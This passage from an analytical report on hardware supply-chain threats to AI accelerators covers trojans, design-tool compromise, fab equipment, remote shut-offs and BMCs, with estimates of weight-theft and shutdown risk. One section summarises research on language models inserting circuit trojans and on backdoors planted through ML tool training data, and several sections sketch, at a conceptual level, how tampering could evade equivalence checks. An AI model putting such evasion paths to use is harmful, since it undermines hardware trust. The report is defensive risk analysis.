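The second figure depends on how common trojans were in the dataset. If half the designs had one, the method wrongly flagged about 1.25% of the clean designs. At that rate, if one licensed block in 1,000 contained a trojan, the method would flag 12 or 13 clean blocks per 1,000 examined, and usually the malicious one too. Engineers could investigate that many. The 7.7% of trojans it missed are a bigger worry, because an attacker with a copy of the detector could keep adjusting a trojan until it passed.

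It is also unclear how well the result carries over to production chips. Popryho and colleagues found that several current detectors failed on industrial-scale designs. They tested networks of gates, while Thorat and colleagues used higher-level code, so the failures don't directly contradict the high scores. They are still a good reason not to rely on those scores. Neither method helps with a block whose contents the buyer never receives.

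Formal verification can provide a stronger guarantee for a narrower question. The buyer writes a rule, such as "the key must never affect this output", and software searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks it. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) cites earlier studies that used this approach to look for leaks and malicious data changes in third-party blocks. But the buyer has to think of the right rule, and the software can often search only a limited number of clock ticks ahead. A chip running at 1 gigahertz goes through about 32 million billion ticks in a year, so a trojan that waited a year could be far outside the search.

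A buyer can also monitor an untrusted block while it runs. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) proposes a checker between a processor and its main memory that monitors what the processor fetches. This could work even if the processor's layout is secret. However, the checker has to come from someone the buyer trusts, and it can't detect misbehaviour that stays inside the processor.

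The same paper cites Rosenbridge, a backdoor that a researcher found in VIA's C3 processor. Like the undocumented functions in the Actel chip, it was part of the processor's own design, so it is weak evidence about sellers of licensed blocks. There appears to be no public case of a seller hiding a trojan in a block for an AI accelerator.

### Broadcom on both sides of the connection

Broadcom helps design accelerators and also sells switch chips to connect them. Its agreement with Google covers both TPUs and networking components for AI racks. This overlap makes network chips a weaker second barrier to theft. If Broadcom supplied circuits for both the accelerator and the network chip meant to contain it, compromising Broadcom alone could be enough for the theft.

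Because Broadcom supplies switches as well as designing accelerators, a compromise there can also affect another company's GPUs. Suppose a developer uses Broadcom switches to connect racks of Nvidia GPUs and racks of Broadcom-designed accelerators. An intruder at Broadcom could shut down the custom accelerators and cut the Nvidia racks off from one another. The GPUs would still work within each rack, so the developer could run smaller jobs but not a training run across the cluster.

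Broadcom's accelerator and switch lines may have separate engineers and files, in which case breaking into one project would not be enough to compromise both. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom has a $73 billion backlog of AI orders, which also gives the company a strong reason to protect its customers' designs. But a large chip company has a strong incentive to reuse a serial link that works. If Broadcom uses the same one in accelerators and switches, an altered copy in its library of circuit blocks could reach both without a second break-in. Google is less exposed inside its TPU pods, where mirrors replace some of the switch chips.

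Marvell is moving towards a similar position. Its deal with Google covers both inference accelerators and network interface controllers, and a trojan in each would give an attacker access to the weights and a way to send them out. Marvell also agreed in November 2026 to buy the laser maker Lumentum for $115 billion, according to CNA's *Marvell forecasts quarterly revenue largely above estimates*. Lasers don't process data, so the purchase matters much less for theft than the network controllers do.

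### Nvidia's connections in rival chips

Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme lets other companies' chips join its scale-up network. Patel and colleagues reported in December 2025 that Trainium4 would have two versions, one using NVLink through a chiplet and the other using UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators. A year later, Head Topics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* still described both connections as part of the plan. According to Kurschat's *Marvell-Aktie schießt hoch* (2026), Nvidia's investment in Marvell is also meant to make Marvell's custom chips easier to combine with Nvidia's networking and processors.

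If a fleet were divided between Nvidia GPUs and Trainium chips, and all the Trainium chips used Nvidia's chiplet, an intruder at Nvidia could disable the GPUs and isolate the Trainium chips. {Nvidia} would then be a minimal cut set for stopping any work that needs more than one accelerator. The UALink version would avoid this dependency.

The chiplet could also read the data it carried unless Amazon encrypted it first, but encryption would stop Nvidia's switches from adding partial sums. If Amazon also adopted NVHBM for the same chip, Nvidia's circuits would handle its memory traffic too.

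### More designers, same foundry

Custom accelerators can protect a developer from a trojan in Nvidia's GPU design. But each custom chip also requires trusting a cloud company's design team, a design partner and sellers of licensed circuit blocks, and TSMC still makes nearly all these chips. Whether using custom chips is worthwhile therefore depends on the type of attack.

Suppose again that an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising any given design firm and a 2% chance of compromising TSMC. With only Nvidia GPUs, the risk of a complete shutdown is about 6.9%. The risk of theft is the same if the attacker already has a way to get data out. Suppose half the GPUs are then replaced with custom accelerators that depend on three design firms: the cloud company, its partner and one block seller. The risk of a complete shutdown falls to about 2.7%, because the attacker must compromise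 either TSMC or both Nvidia and one of those three firms. If both halves run the same model, the risk of theft rises to about 20%.

The comparison is a little unfair to custom chips, since Nvidia also licenses some blocks. If the cloud company could verify the layout well enough that it no longer had to trust the partner, the risk of theft would fall to about 16%. But if an intruder at Nvidia could also disable the custom half through an NVLink chiplet, the shutdown risk would return to 6.9%, and theft would still be more likely than with Nvidia GPUs alone.

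A few custom chips may eventually be made at a foundry other than TSMC. In June, Saleem (2026) reported in *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* that Marvell would design a TPU networking chip for Intel to manufacture, but neither the plan nor the chip's exact role appears to be officially confirmed. The chip could be a barrier to weight theft that doesn't depend on TSMC, but only if it enforced limits on outgoing data and couldn't read the weights.

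Custom chips are also becoming available to companies that didn't help design them. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027. This will let those customers buy fewer Nvidia GPUs, but they will be no better able to check a Trainium chip than a GPU unless Amazon shares its code and layout.

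## Chip design software

A cloud company uses software it can't fully inspect to check its design partner's layout or search a licensed block for trojans. Similar software, often from the same vendor, produced the layout. An intruder at that vendor could try to alter the chip, the check or both for every chip designer that uses the tools.

### From circuit code to layout

Synthesis turns circuit code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Placement and routing then turn the netlist into a layout.

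The designer checks the result in several ways. Timing analysis calculates whether every signal arrives before the next clock tick, even if the chip is hot or its transistors are slow. Equivalence checking, which Annapurna could use on Alchip's work, proves that the gates match the circuit code. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), designers repeat this proof after every major translation step because the tools can introduce errors. Physical sign-off checks that the layout follows the foundry's drawing rules and that its transistors and wires match the netlist.

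The shares in the table are estimates from Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*.

| Step | Leading products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler | 84–85% |
| Placement and routing | Synopsys IC Compiler II and Fusion Compiler, Cadence Innovus | Mostly split between the two vendors |
| Timing analysis | Synopsys PrimeTime | Over 90% |
| Equivalence checking | Synopsys Formality, Cadence Conformal | No estimate |
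| Physical sign-off | Siemens Calibre | Over 85% |

In May 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues put the combined market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens at over 85%. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Slash 10% of Workforce After $35 Billion Ansys Acquisition* (2025) gives a forecast of 75% for 2025. The first figure includes licensed circuit blocks and hardware that imitates unfinished chips, so the two figures are probably based on different definitions of the market.

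Both totals understate how much accelerator designers depend on single vendors, because one company dominates several of the steps. Changing foundries wouldn't necessarily reduce this dependence, since TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require layouts to pass Calibre. A developer that divides its fleet between Nvidia GPUs and custom accelerators has two chip designers, but both probably use Synopsys for synthesis and timing, so compromised Synopsys tools could affect both kinds of chip.

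### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate readable source code into instructions a processor can run.

In Thompson's example, an attacker changes a compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code could see this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source. Compiling the clean source with the malicious compiler then produces another malicious compiler, which still adds the back door to the login program, even though neither program's source code shows any sign of it.

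Like a compiler, a synthesis tool translates readable code into a form that few people read. A malicious one could add a trojan to the netlist it outputs, and nobody would find it by reading the circuit code. But the tool can't pass the malicious code on to new versions of itself, as Thompson's compiler does, because it produces circuits, not synthesis tools. The vendor builds the tool with an ordinary compiler, so Thompson's original attack could still compromise it.

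The analogy also fails because chip designers routinely check that the translated design matches the original, while few programmers prove that a compiled program matches its source. Programmers can counter Thompson's attack by building the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results. An equivalence checker from another vendor gives a chip designer somewhat similar protection.

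Thompson's compiler also had a known target, the login program. A synthesis tool processes different designs for different customers, so a trojan meant to steal weights would have to fit each design. The tool could more easily recognise a licensed processor core that appears in many chips. Disabling chips requires even less knowledge of the design, because a hidden counter that eventually stopped the clock would work in almost any processor.

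The 2015 XcodeGhost attack spread this kind of general-purpose payload through a software development tool. Someone altered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps, and put them on a Chinese file-sharing service. Many developers downloaded them because Apple's servers were slow from China. Each app built with an altered copy contained added code that collected information about the phone. The developers' source code was clean, and infected apps, including the messaging app WeChat, passed Apple's review.

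The attacker didn't have to break into Apple. Chip companies normally get their design tools directly from the vendor under a licence, so the same trick would be harder to use against them. The consequences could last longer, though, because a trojan can't be removed from a finished chip, whereas an app developer can release a clean version within days.

### Experiments with tampered tools

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov showed in *Circuit CAD Tools as a Security Threat* that an attacker could compromise a chip by tampering with design tools or the scripts that run them. The chip designer's own engineers usually write those scripts, so an attacker who alters one may not need to compromise a software vendor.

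*CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019) examined tools for every stage from synthesis to testing and concluded that all of them were potential threats, to different degrees. It demonstrated attacks on several test designs, including Arm's Cortex-M0, a commercial processor core. The Cortex-M0 is a more realistic target than a textbook circuit, but it is tiny compared with a GPU.

One of those stages, high-level synthesis, converts software-like code into circuit code before ordinary synthesis. Pilato and colleagues named its malicious use "black-hat high-level synthesis" in 2019. According to *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026), a compromised tool could add hidden logic or make the circuit waste resources. The later equivalence check between circuit code and netlist wouldn't catch the trojan, because it is already in the circuit code. To find it, the designer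 would have to compare that code with the original program.

In *FuCE*, Debnath (2021) tested an automated search for trojans in designs made with high-level synthesis. It combines fuzzing, which tries many varied inputs, with concolic execution, which calculates inputs to reach parts of the design that fuzzing missed. The search found trojans faster and with fewer test cases. But high-level synthesis may matter less for large accelerators, since Wong and colleagues describe engineers writing most circuit code directly.

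Hashmat and colleagues also found that 62% of the shared libraries used by Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, came from third parties. A shared library is a file of ready-made code that several programs can use. They found library versions more than a decade old in some design tools.

They then used malicious libraries in three experiments on Yosys. In one, a fake version of a library that unpacks compressed files secretly saved a copy of the circuit design. In another, Yosys received a false or empty file in place of the design, so synthesis failed. In the last, the library inserted a line into the circuit code as Yosys read it, and the resulting netlist contained an invalid component.

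This last experiment shows that a library can change a design without changing the original file. But the invalid component made the later timing and layout steps fail, so engineers would have noticed it. The researchers also installed the malicious libraries themselves, so they didn't test how hard it would be to get one into a chip company. Their estimate of 717 possible attacks comes from combining categories in a model, and they rated only 60 as highly feasible.

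Commercial tools contain open-source code too. Hashmat and colleagues cite Cadence's 2024 annual report, in which the company acknowledges that attackers might exploit vulnerabilities in that code. There appears to be no public case of a tampered design tool adding a trojan to a commercial chip.

### One vendor builds and another checks

Suppose a designer uses Synopsys software for synthesis, placement and routing, Cadence's Conformal for equivalence checking, and Siemens' Calibre for physical sign-off. If an intruder at Synopsys made the synthesis tool add a trojan to the netlist, Conformal would detect that the netlist no longer matched the circuit code, so the intruder would also have to compromise Cadence.

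The intruder could instead leave the netlist clean and add the trojan only to the layout. Conformal would not detect it, but Calibre would detect that the layout doesn't match the netlist. The first attack therefore requires compromising two suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, and the second requires compromising Synopsys and Siemens, provided that the checking tools can't write to the design files.

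If the designer replaces Conformal with Synopsys's own checker, Formality, an intruder with access to all of Synopsys's products could add the trojan to both the netlist and the layout and make Formality report a match. Calibre wouldn't catch the trojan, because the layout and the netlist would agree. Synopsys alone would then be a minimal cut set.

If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of compromising each vendor, the chance of inserting a trojan this way would be 5% in the flow that relies on Formality and about 0.5% in the mixed flow.

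Many designers don't get the benefit of a second vendor. Synopsys claimed in 2023 that roughly two-thirds of 3 nm designs used only its tools, presumably apart from Calibre. Kundojjala and colleagues explain that large customers often buy a bundle of tools under one contract, which gives them little reason to try a competitor's. Bundling saves them money and the tools work together more smoothly, but they lose the independent check that a second vendor's tools would provide.

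Even a mixed flow can have a single point of failure. Suppose the Synopsys and Cadence tools shared a tampered library that inserted a valid line into the circuit code whenever either tool read the code. Conformal would find that the netlist matched the code, because it would read the same inserted line, and an engineer who opened the original file would see nothing wrong. The library's maintainer alone would be a minimal cut set. If an attacker had a 1% chance of compromising such a library, the risk in the mixed flow would rise from about 0.5% to about 1.5%.

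Common file formats make shared code more likely, because two vendors may use the same ready-made library to read them. The weakness is the shared code, not the format, and a designer can write a separate reader if the format is published.

False information in a shared file can also mislead both tools. The standard cell library, for example, describes what each cell does. If one description is wrong, the builder can produce a netlist that passes the checker but behaves differently in silicon. The designer may get the library from the foundry, which it already has to trust, or from a software vendor such as Synopsys, which also sells circuit blocks. In the second case, {Synopsys} could again be enough, especially if the data that Calibre uses to check the cells came from the same library.

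The instructions engineers give a checking tool matter as much as the tool itself. Popryho and colleagues used equivalence checking to confirm that their harmless trojan-like circuits left a design's normal behaviour unchanged. They set the checker to hold the trigger inactive and examine only the edited region, and rejected any circuit that failed. An insider who wrote similar instructions for a production chip could hide a real trojan without compromising any vendor. Requiring a second engineer to review the instructions would make this harder.

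Equivalence checking doesn't cover timing either. Hashmat and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which a tampered library makes a timing tool accept signals that arrive too late. A chip with this flaw might return wrong results when hot, though electrical tests would probably catch many of the failures. A designer that lays out a chip with Synopsys software and approves its timing with PrimeTime, also a Synopsys tool, relies on Synopsys alone for correct timing, whichever equivalence checker it uses.

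### Nvidia's investment, AI agents and cloud tools

In December 2025, Nvidia invested $2 billion in Synopsys and expanded a partnership that uses Nvidia GPUs to speed up chip design, according to ABI Research. Like Nvidia's stake in Marvell, the investment is only weak evidence of a common cause.

Running Synopsys's tools on Nvidia's GPUs could matter more, because a trojan in a GPU could in principle alter the next chip while the GPU was helping to design it. This would be a hardware version of Thompson's self-reproducing compiler. But the trojan would have to detect the design software from inside the GPU, and an equivalence check run on ordinary processors could expose the change.

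AI tools may weaken the checks in a different way. Cadence says customers had completed more than 1,000 chip designs with its AI optimiser, Cerebrus, by early 2025. When an optimiser improves a layout, the circuit code is still available as a reference for checking. But if an AI agent writes or edits the circuit code, it changes that reference, so equivalence checking can't reveal a trojan the agent put there.

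*CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model helps a user find a weak point in circuit code and insert a trojan. The system is meant to help researchers produce realistic test cases, but an intruder who controlled a design agent might use a model in the same way. *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD* (Liu, Tan and colleagues) examines how a malicious insider could plant a backdoor through a tool's training data. In its example, the backdoor was meant to make a tool that looks for shapes likely to print badly on the wafer overlook some of them.

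AI can also help check chip designs for security flaws. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write security tests for a control module in NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. Whether this is a real vulnerability depends on the rest of the chip. The researchers stress that engineers should rely on AI-generated checks only when simulation or formal proof supports them.

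If one model writes both the circuit code and the tests, a backdoor in the model could affect both, so the chip designer has to trust the model's developer. Using a different model for the tests would help, but different models can share weaknesses, as Nogueira and colleagues showed in experiments on AI-written programs.

Cloud hosting can also undo the separation between vendors. Kundojjala and colleagues cite two examples of hosted tools, Synopsys on Amazon's cloud and Cadence on Microsoft's. If a designer ran both vendors' tools on one cloud, an intruder who controlled the machines could alter the files that both tools read, or replace the checker's report, without compromising either vendor.

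An attacker might gain that control through a design file. *HeisenTrojans* (2023) describes malicious files that exploit bugs in a design tool to take over the machine running it, including machines in the cloud. The files add no malicious circuit, so checking the hardware design won't reveal the attack. A designer can reduce this risk by running the final equivalence check on a separate, isolated machine with a protected copy of the circuit code. The check would still depend on any software library or cell description that the two vendors' tools share.

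## Fab equipment and remote access

TSMC and its rivals buy most of the machines in their plants from a few specialist firms, whose engineers and software support the machines for as long as they run. An intruder at one of these firms might reach several chipmakers at once, much as an intruder at a design software vendor might reach several chip designers. But most of the machines never receive a customer's layout file, which limits what the intruder could do to a chip.

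### Equipment makers and their customers

| Company | Country | Main machines | Do they receive the circuit pattern as data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography | No, but ASML's mask-preparation software does |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching, doping | No |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition | No |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating, etching, deposition | No |
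| KLA | United States | Measurement and inspection of wafers and masks | Sometimes |
| IMS | Austria | Mask writing | Yes |
| NuFlare | Japan | Mask writing and inspection | Yes |
| Lasertec | Japan | Mask inspection | Sometimes |

ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA all sell to TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Intel. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of a chip. According to Jacobs in *ASML slashes 1,700 jobs even as demand for chipmaking machines hits record*, TSMC, Samsung and Intel rely exclusively on ASML's technology for their next generations of chips. SK hynix and Micron use EUV for some layers of their newest DRAM. A fleet can therefore depend on one lithography company even if its memory comes from three brands and its accelerators come from two foundries.

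### Stopping a machine and changing a circuit

An intruder who controls a machine's software can stop the machine. If every EUV machine stopped, production of advanced chips would soon halt, but the accelerators already in data centres would keep working. The developer would lose new and replacement chips but keep control of the ones it had, so for this attack ASML is a supply bottleneck rather than a point of trust.

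To harm finished chips, an intruder has to keep the machine running but make it do its work badly. Etching and deposition machines follow recipes, which can't single out a few transistors. A lithography machine controls the focus and strength of the light, but the mask determines the shapes. Some lithography machines can vary the exposure across a die to even out the results, so an intruder might weaken one region more than others. But at 3 nm, a square millimetre contains more than 100 million transistors, so an intruder couldn't build a trigger by weakening a whole region. Doping machines have a similar limit. The trojan designed by Becker and colleagues needs unusual doping in selected transistors, but the masks determine which transistors the machine dopes.

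An intruder could still try to produce wires or insulation that pass the tests but fail later. One altered machine might affect a large share of a plant's output. Suppose a plant has ten interchangeable etching machines and each wafer is etched 20 times. If the plant picks a machine at random each time, about 88% of wafers will pass through the altered one at least once. But chipmakers measure wafers between steps, often with KLA's machines, and compare the results from different processing machines. A flaw large enough to ruin chips within a few years could well show up in those measurements.

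A compromised equipment maker could give an attacker a way into several chipmakers at once. An attacker who wanted the memory in nearly every GPU of a mixed-brand fleet to fail early would normally have to compromise SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. If all three used the same vendor's machines for the same step, an altered software update from that vendor might reach all three. The attacker would still have to create a flaw that worked in three different manufacturing processes and went undetected by each company's measurements.

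### Machines that handle the pattern

Mask-preparation software and mask writers are different because they receive the pattern itself. ASML, Siemens and Synopsys sell software that adjusts a layout's shapes before mask making. A mask writer then draws each adjusted layer with electron beams. A change at either stage could alter the circuit on every wafer printed from the masks.

Altered preparation software would be the more powerful of the two, because it can process all the layers of a design and runs after the chip designer has finished checking the layout. Mask inspection wouldn't catch a change already in the data. But foundries also simulate what the adjusted shapes will print and compare the result with the original layout, which could reveal an added transistor. If one vendor supplied the software for both the adjustment and the simulation, that vendor alone could be a minimal cut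 set.

A mask writer draws one layer at a time. A new logic gate needs matching shapes in several layers, so a compromised machine would have to recognise the same chip each time, and different machines might draw different layers. The change would also have to get past inspection. A mask for a reticle-sized die has room for only one copy, so inspectors have to compare it with the design data instead of with a second copy on the same mask. If IMS made the writer and KLA made the inspection machine, an attacker would have to compromise both firms. NuFlare sells both kinds of machine, so {NuFlare} could be a minimal cut set in a mask shop that used its machines for both jobs.

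An intruder could use an inspection machine to hide a change but not to make one. If the machine holds the pattern for comparison, the intruder could also copy the pattern and use it to plan a trojan to insert elsewhere. KLA's wafer inspection machines pose a smaller version of this risk when they load parts of a layout to decide where to look for defects.

There appears to be no public account of which mask writers and preparation programs TSMC uses for which chips, so outsiders can't calculate any one vendor's reach. There also appears to be no public case of an attacker using either to add a trojan. Ownership links some of the firms. In 2023 Intel sold about 10% of IMS to TSMC and kept a majority. Because a majority owner can appoint managers, Intel is a more plausible common cause of compromise than Nvidia, which has small stakes in Marvell and Synopsys.

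### Engineers, diagnostics and updates

Equipment makers usually keep service engineers at or near large plants. The engineers install machines, replace parts and bring in computers and test instruments, any of which could carry malware. They can do much of the diagnosis remotely if the chipmaker allows a connection. Software updates give an equipment maker deeper access because the new code runs the machine, and the same code may go to many customers. A chipmaker can try an update on one machine first, but a malicious function set to activate several months later would pass that trial.

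Chipmakers can limit these risks by lending visiting engineers their own laptops, scanning incoming files and routing diagnostic data through a gateway that their own staff control. The gateway can remove recipes from the logs before they leave the fab. Logs from an etching machine would reveal its settings and faults but not the chip's circuit.

A fab's security also depends on its vendors' security. TSMC warned in its annual report for 2018 that it has to share highly sensitive information with some outside service providers and can't be sure all of them will follow its security rules. It added that attackers could target those providers' networks at TSMC's sites and their cloud servers elsewhere. TSMC didn't say whether the providers include equipment makers.

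### ASML's reported remote shut-off

A May 2024 Bloomberg report, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if mainland China invades*, described a way to shut down TSMC's EUV machines. According to the version in the Bangkok Post, the Dutch government asked ASML what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, and ASML reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. The sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

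The report linked the shut-off to the regular servicing and updates that the machines need. That is technically plausible. As TNW (2024) noted, ASML says on its website that its software "steers and controls" its lithography systems, but this doesn't establish that the company can send a stop command without the customer's help.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, later confirmed that the company monitors its machines, in an interview summarised in HotNews.ro's *Șeful celei mai valoroase companii din Europa a explicat cum au fost*. ASML also circulated a document in Washington in 2026 to rebut suspicions that one of its EUV machines was in China. In it, ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use and claimed that it can detect any "loss of connectivity", according to Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. So the machines normally have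 some connection to ASML. But this doesn't show that ASML can shut them off remotely, because monitoring only requires the machines to send data, not to receive commands.

A chipmaker that feared such a command could disconnect its machines, but it would still need ASML's spare parts. The anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the machines quickly stop working without them. Governments can exploit this dependence too. Alliancy's *Champions européens* describes a US bill of April 2026 that could restrict maintenance of machines already in China.

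An intruder who gained control of a remote shut-off could stop the EUV machines of several competing chipmakers, so the shut-off is a serious shared risk to their production. Controlling it would not give the intruder access to customers' designs. ASML says it can't access its customers' proprietary data. Under some service contracts, customers such as TSMC do part of the routine maintenance themselves.

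### Malware in a new machine, 2018

On 3 August 2018, malware spread through TSMC's plants in Taiwan. It came in on a new machine, which staff had connected to the network after making a mistake while installing its software. TSMC later acknowledged that its firewalls had failed to stop the malware from spreading. According to ITPro's *TSMC cyber attack was apparently caused by WannaCry* (2018), the malware was apparently WannaCry, which copies itself from one Windows computer to another without human help. More than a year before the incident, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploits.

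By the afternoon of 5 August, about 80% of the affected machines were working again, and TSMC (2018) expected the rest to recover the next day. It estimated that the incident would cut that quarter's revenue by about 3%, and said it was confident it would recover the delayed shipments in the following quarter. The eventual loss was NT$2.6 billion, or $85 million. According to Fortune (2018), a virus had never shut down a TSMC facility before.

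This is strong evidence that one infected machine could disrupt several plants, so the plants were not independent for this kind of attack. TSMC has since introduced stronger controls between machines and between plants, and an automated system that blocks unprotected machines. The incident is much weaker evidence that an attacker could change a chip's circuits. WannaCry locks files for ransom, and nobody appears to have aimed it at TSMC. TSMC said the malware did not compromise the integrity of its data or any confidential information, though no independent source appears to have publicly confirmed this.

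### Ransomware at a parts supplier, 2023

MKS Instruments, an American company, makes parts for other firms' equipment. Its *Annual Report 2022* lists uses for these parts in deposition, etching, lithography, measurement and inspection, so machines from vendors that look independent can all contain MKS parts.

On 3 February 2023, MKS Instruments discovered ransomware in its systems. Its *Form 8-K* (2023) says the ransomware affected production-related systems and that the company suspended work at some sites. MKS had expected revenue of about $1 billion for the quarter and put the loss at $200 million or more, according to Manufacturing Dive. Its sales to the semiconductor industry fell from $503 million in the previous quarter to $309 million, though weaker demand may explain part of the drop. MKS had restored its operations by early May, when it published its results (MKS Instruments, 2023).

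In February, while MKS was still recovering, Applied Materials warned that an attack on a supplier would cut its next quarter's sales by about $250 million, or roughly 4%. Applied didn't name the supplier, but analysts identified it as MKS, according to The Record's *Semiconductor industry giant says ransomware attack on supplier will cost it*. If the analysts were right, the attack on one parts maker delayed deliveries from a much larger company.

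An intruder in a factory's production systems might be able to alter the software in the parts it ships. MKS reported no such tampering in its first filing after the attack, and the known effects were delays and lost sales. A tampered power supply in an etching machine, for example, could make the etching uneven, but it would have no copy of the circuit pattern.

### Process secrets and Tokyo Electron, 2025

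TSMC reported the theft of its 2 nm process secrets to the authorities in July 2025, nearly two years after it began. The engineer who organised the theft had worked at TSMC on reducing the share of defective chips, then joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. The stolen data concerned the etching machines used in 2 nm production, and Tokyo Electron could have used it to evaluate and improve its own machines, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Chan reports that the judge thought the engineer had mainly wanted to improve his performance at work.

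Investigators also found TSMC secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage, and prosecutors accused the company of supervising the engineer poorly. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2 nm technology had reached third parties. The subsidiary told Reuters it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling in TSMC*).

The thieves got the data through former colleagues, without using a service connection or a machine's software, so tighter controls on remote access would not have stopped them. The case shows that an equipment vendor's employees can have a commercial motive and the personal contacts to obtain a chipmaker's process data. Such data could help an attacker design a flaw that measurements would not detect, but it wouldn't reveal what any customer's circuit does. Nobody in the case was accused of altering a machine or a chip.

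### Security standards for equipment

TSMC led the development of E187, a security standard for fab equipment that the chip industry association SEMI published in January 2022. The standard has 12 core requirements, which SEMI says cover areas such as secure operating systems, patches, access control and logs. According to SEMI, a second standard, E188, deals with malware that could get in when a supplier installs, repairs or updates a machine. A third, E191, lets machines report which operating system version they run.

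SEMI reports, in a passage on TSMC's plants, that E187 became a requirement in purchase contracts in 2023. Manufacturing Dive describes it as a key purchasing requirement for many leading manufacturers. It was also SEMI's second-best-selling standard in 2022 and 2023, according to Cho in *Expanding on Taiwan's SEMI E187 Development*, though sales don't show how many machines comply. Requirements in new contracts don't cover machines a plant already owns, which can stay in use for decades.

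The Administration for Digital Industries and SEMI's *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026) sets out Taiwan's formal certification process, in which an accredited laboratory tests a machine and a separate body decides whether to certify it for three years. The people who assess the test reports need at least a year of security experience but only six hours of security courses. That may be enough to confirm that a machine has current software and working access controls, but probably not to find a malicious function that a vendor's own programmer has hidden among millions of lines of code.

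E187 and E188 would make a repeat of the 2018 infection less likely. They offer less protection against an intruder who adds malicious code to a vendor's official update, because the update would carry a valid signature and a malware scanner might not recognise the code.

The US standards agency NIST has drafted broader guidance for chip manufacturing. Staff of ASML and Applied Materials co-wrote the draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Lynn, Baks and colleagues, 2025). NIST released it in February 2025 and extended the comment period from April to the end of July, but does not appear to have published a final version. According to NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, the profile is voluntary and supplements existing standards. There appear to be no public figures on how many chipmakers or equipment vendors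 use it.

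## Management, retimer, PCIe switch and power chips

Some of the cheapest chips in a server control the most expensive ones, so what an attacker could do with a trojan depends on the chip's connections, not its price. ASPEED, the Taiwanese company that leads the market for baseboard management controllers (BMCs), made a net profit of NT$887 million (roughly $27 million) in the first quarter of 2025, according to Taipei Times. That is tiny beside Nvidia's earnings, yet one of ASPEED's chips can switch off a tray that holds four GPUs.

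| Chip | What it controls | Data it handles | Plausible harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Power, startup and firmware updates | Management commands, sometimes the host processor's memory | Shutdown, and possibly theft or corruption through altered startup software |
| Retimer | One high-speed connection | Everything on that connection | Shutdown or corruption, and theft if the data has a way out |
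| PCIe switch | Connections between chips in a server or rack | Everything sent through it | The same as a retimer, across more connections |
| Power controller | A processor's voltage | None, though it measures current | Shutdown, permanent damage or random errors |

### Baseboard management controllers

A BMC is a small computer with its own memory and storage. It starts as soon as the server is plugged in, before the main processor, and keeps running after the main processor shuts down (Moore, *Lights Out*, 2026). Whoever controls the BMC can choose which disk the server starts from. Reinstalling the server's operating system does not change the BMC's own software.

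A malicious BMC can therefore easily shut down a server. Stealing model weights is harder, because model data doesn't normally pass through the BMC. According to Moore, some older HPE controllers could read and write a 16-megabyte window of the host processor's memory without the operating system detecting it. He found this harder with ASPEED's chips, and a server can be configured to block it. A BMC could instead give the server altered startup software that reads the weights from memory, unless the server checks that software's signature.

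The BMC can also send data out over the management network. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists 1-gigabit-per-second ports for this network in an earlier NVL72 system, fast enough to copy one terabyte in a little over two hours. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an AI policy institute's report drawing on 21 security experts, names management networks as a possible route for stolen weights. If such a network were connected to the internet and the servers accepted altered startup software, {ASPEED} could be a minimal cut set for theft. A developer can prevent this by isolating the network, but isolation won't stop a timer inside the chip from shutting the server down.

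ASPEED had 70% of the world BMC market in late 2024, according to Taipei Times (2024), and DIGITIMES has since described it as still dominant. TSMC makes ASPEED's chips, using a 28 nm process for the AST2600 in current racks and a 12 nm process for its successor, the AST2700. ASPEED's main rival is Nuvoton, also Taiwanese. Huang and Wang reported in *Nuvoton readies Microsoft co-developed BMC chip for mass production in 2025* that Microsoft had helped develop one of Nuvoton's controllers.

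Nvidia designs its own management boards but doesn't appear to make its own BMC chip. Chu and colleagues found an ASPEED AST2600 on the BlueField-4 module of the Vera Rubin rack. An Nvidia engineer described a separate management board in a Linux patch, and it uses the same chip. Large cloud companies usually replace both with their own designs, but those may still contain an ASPEED chip.

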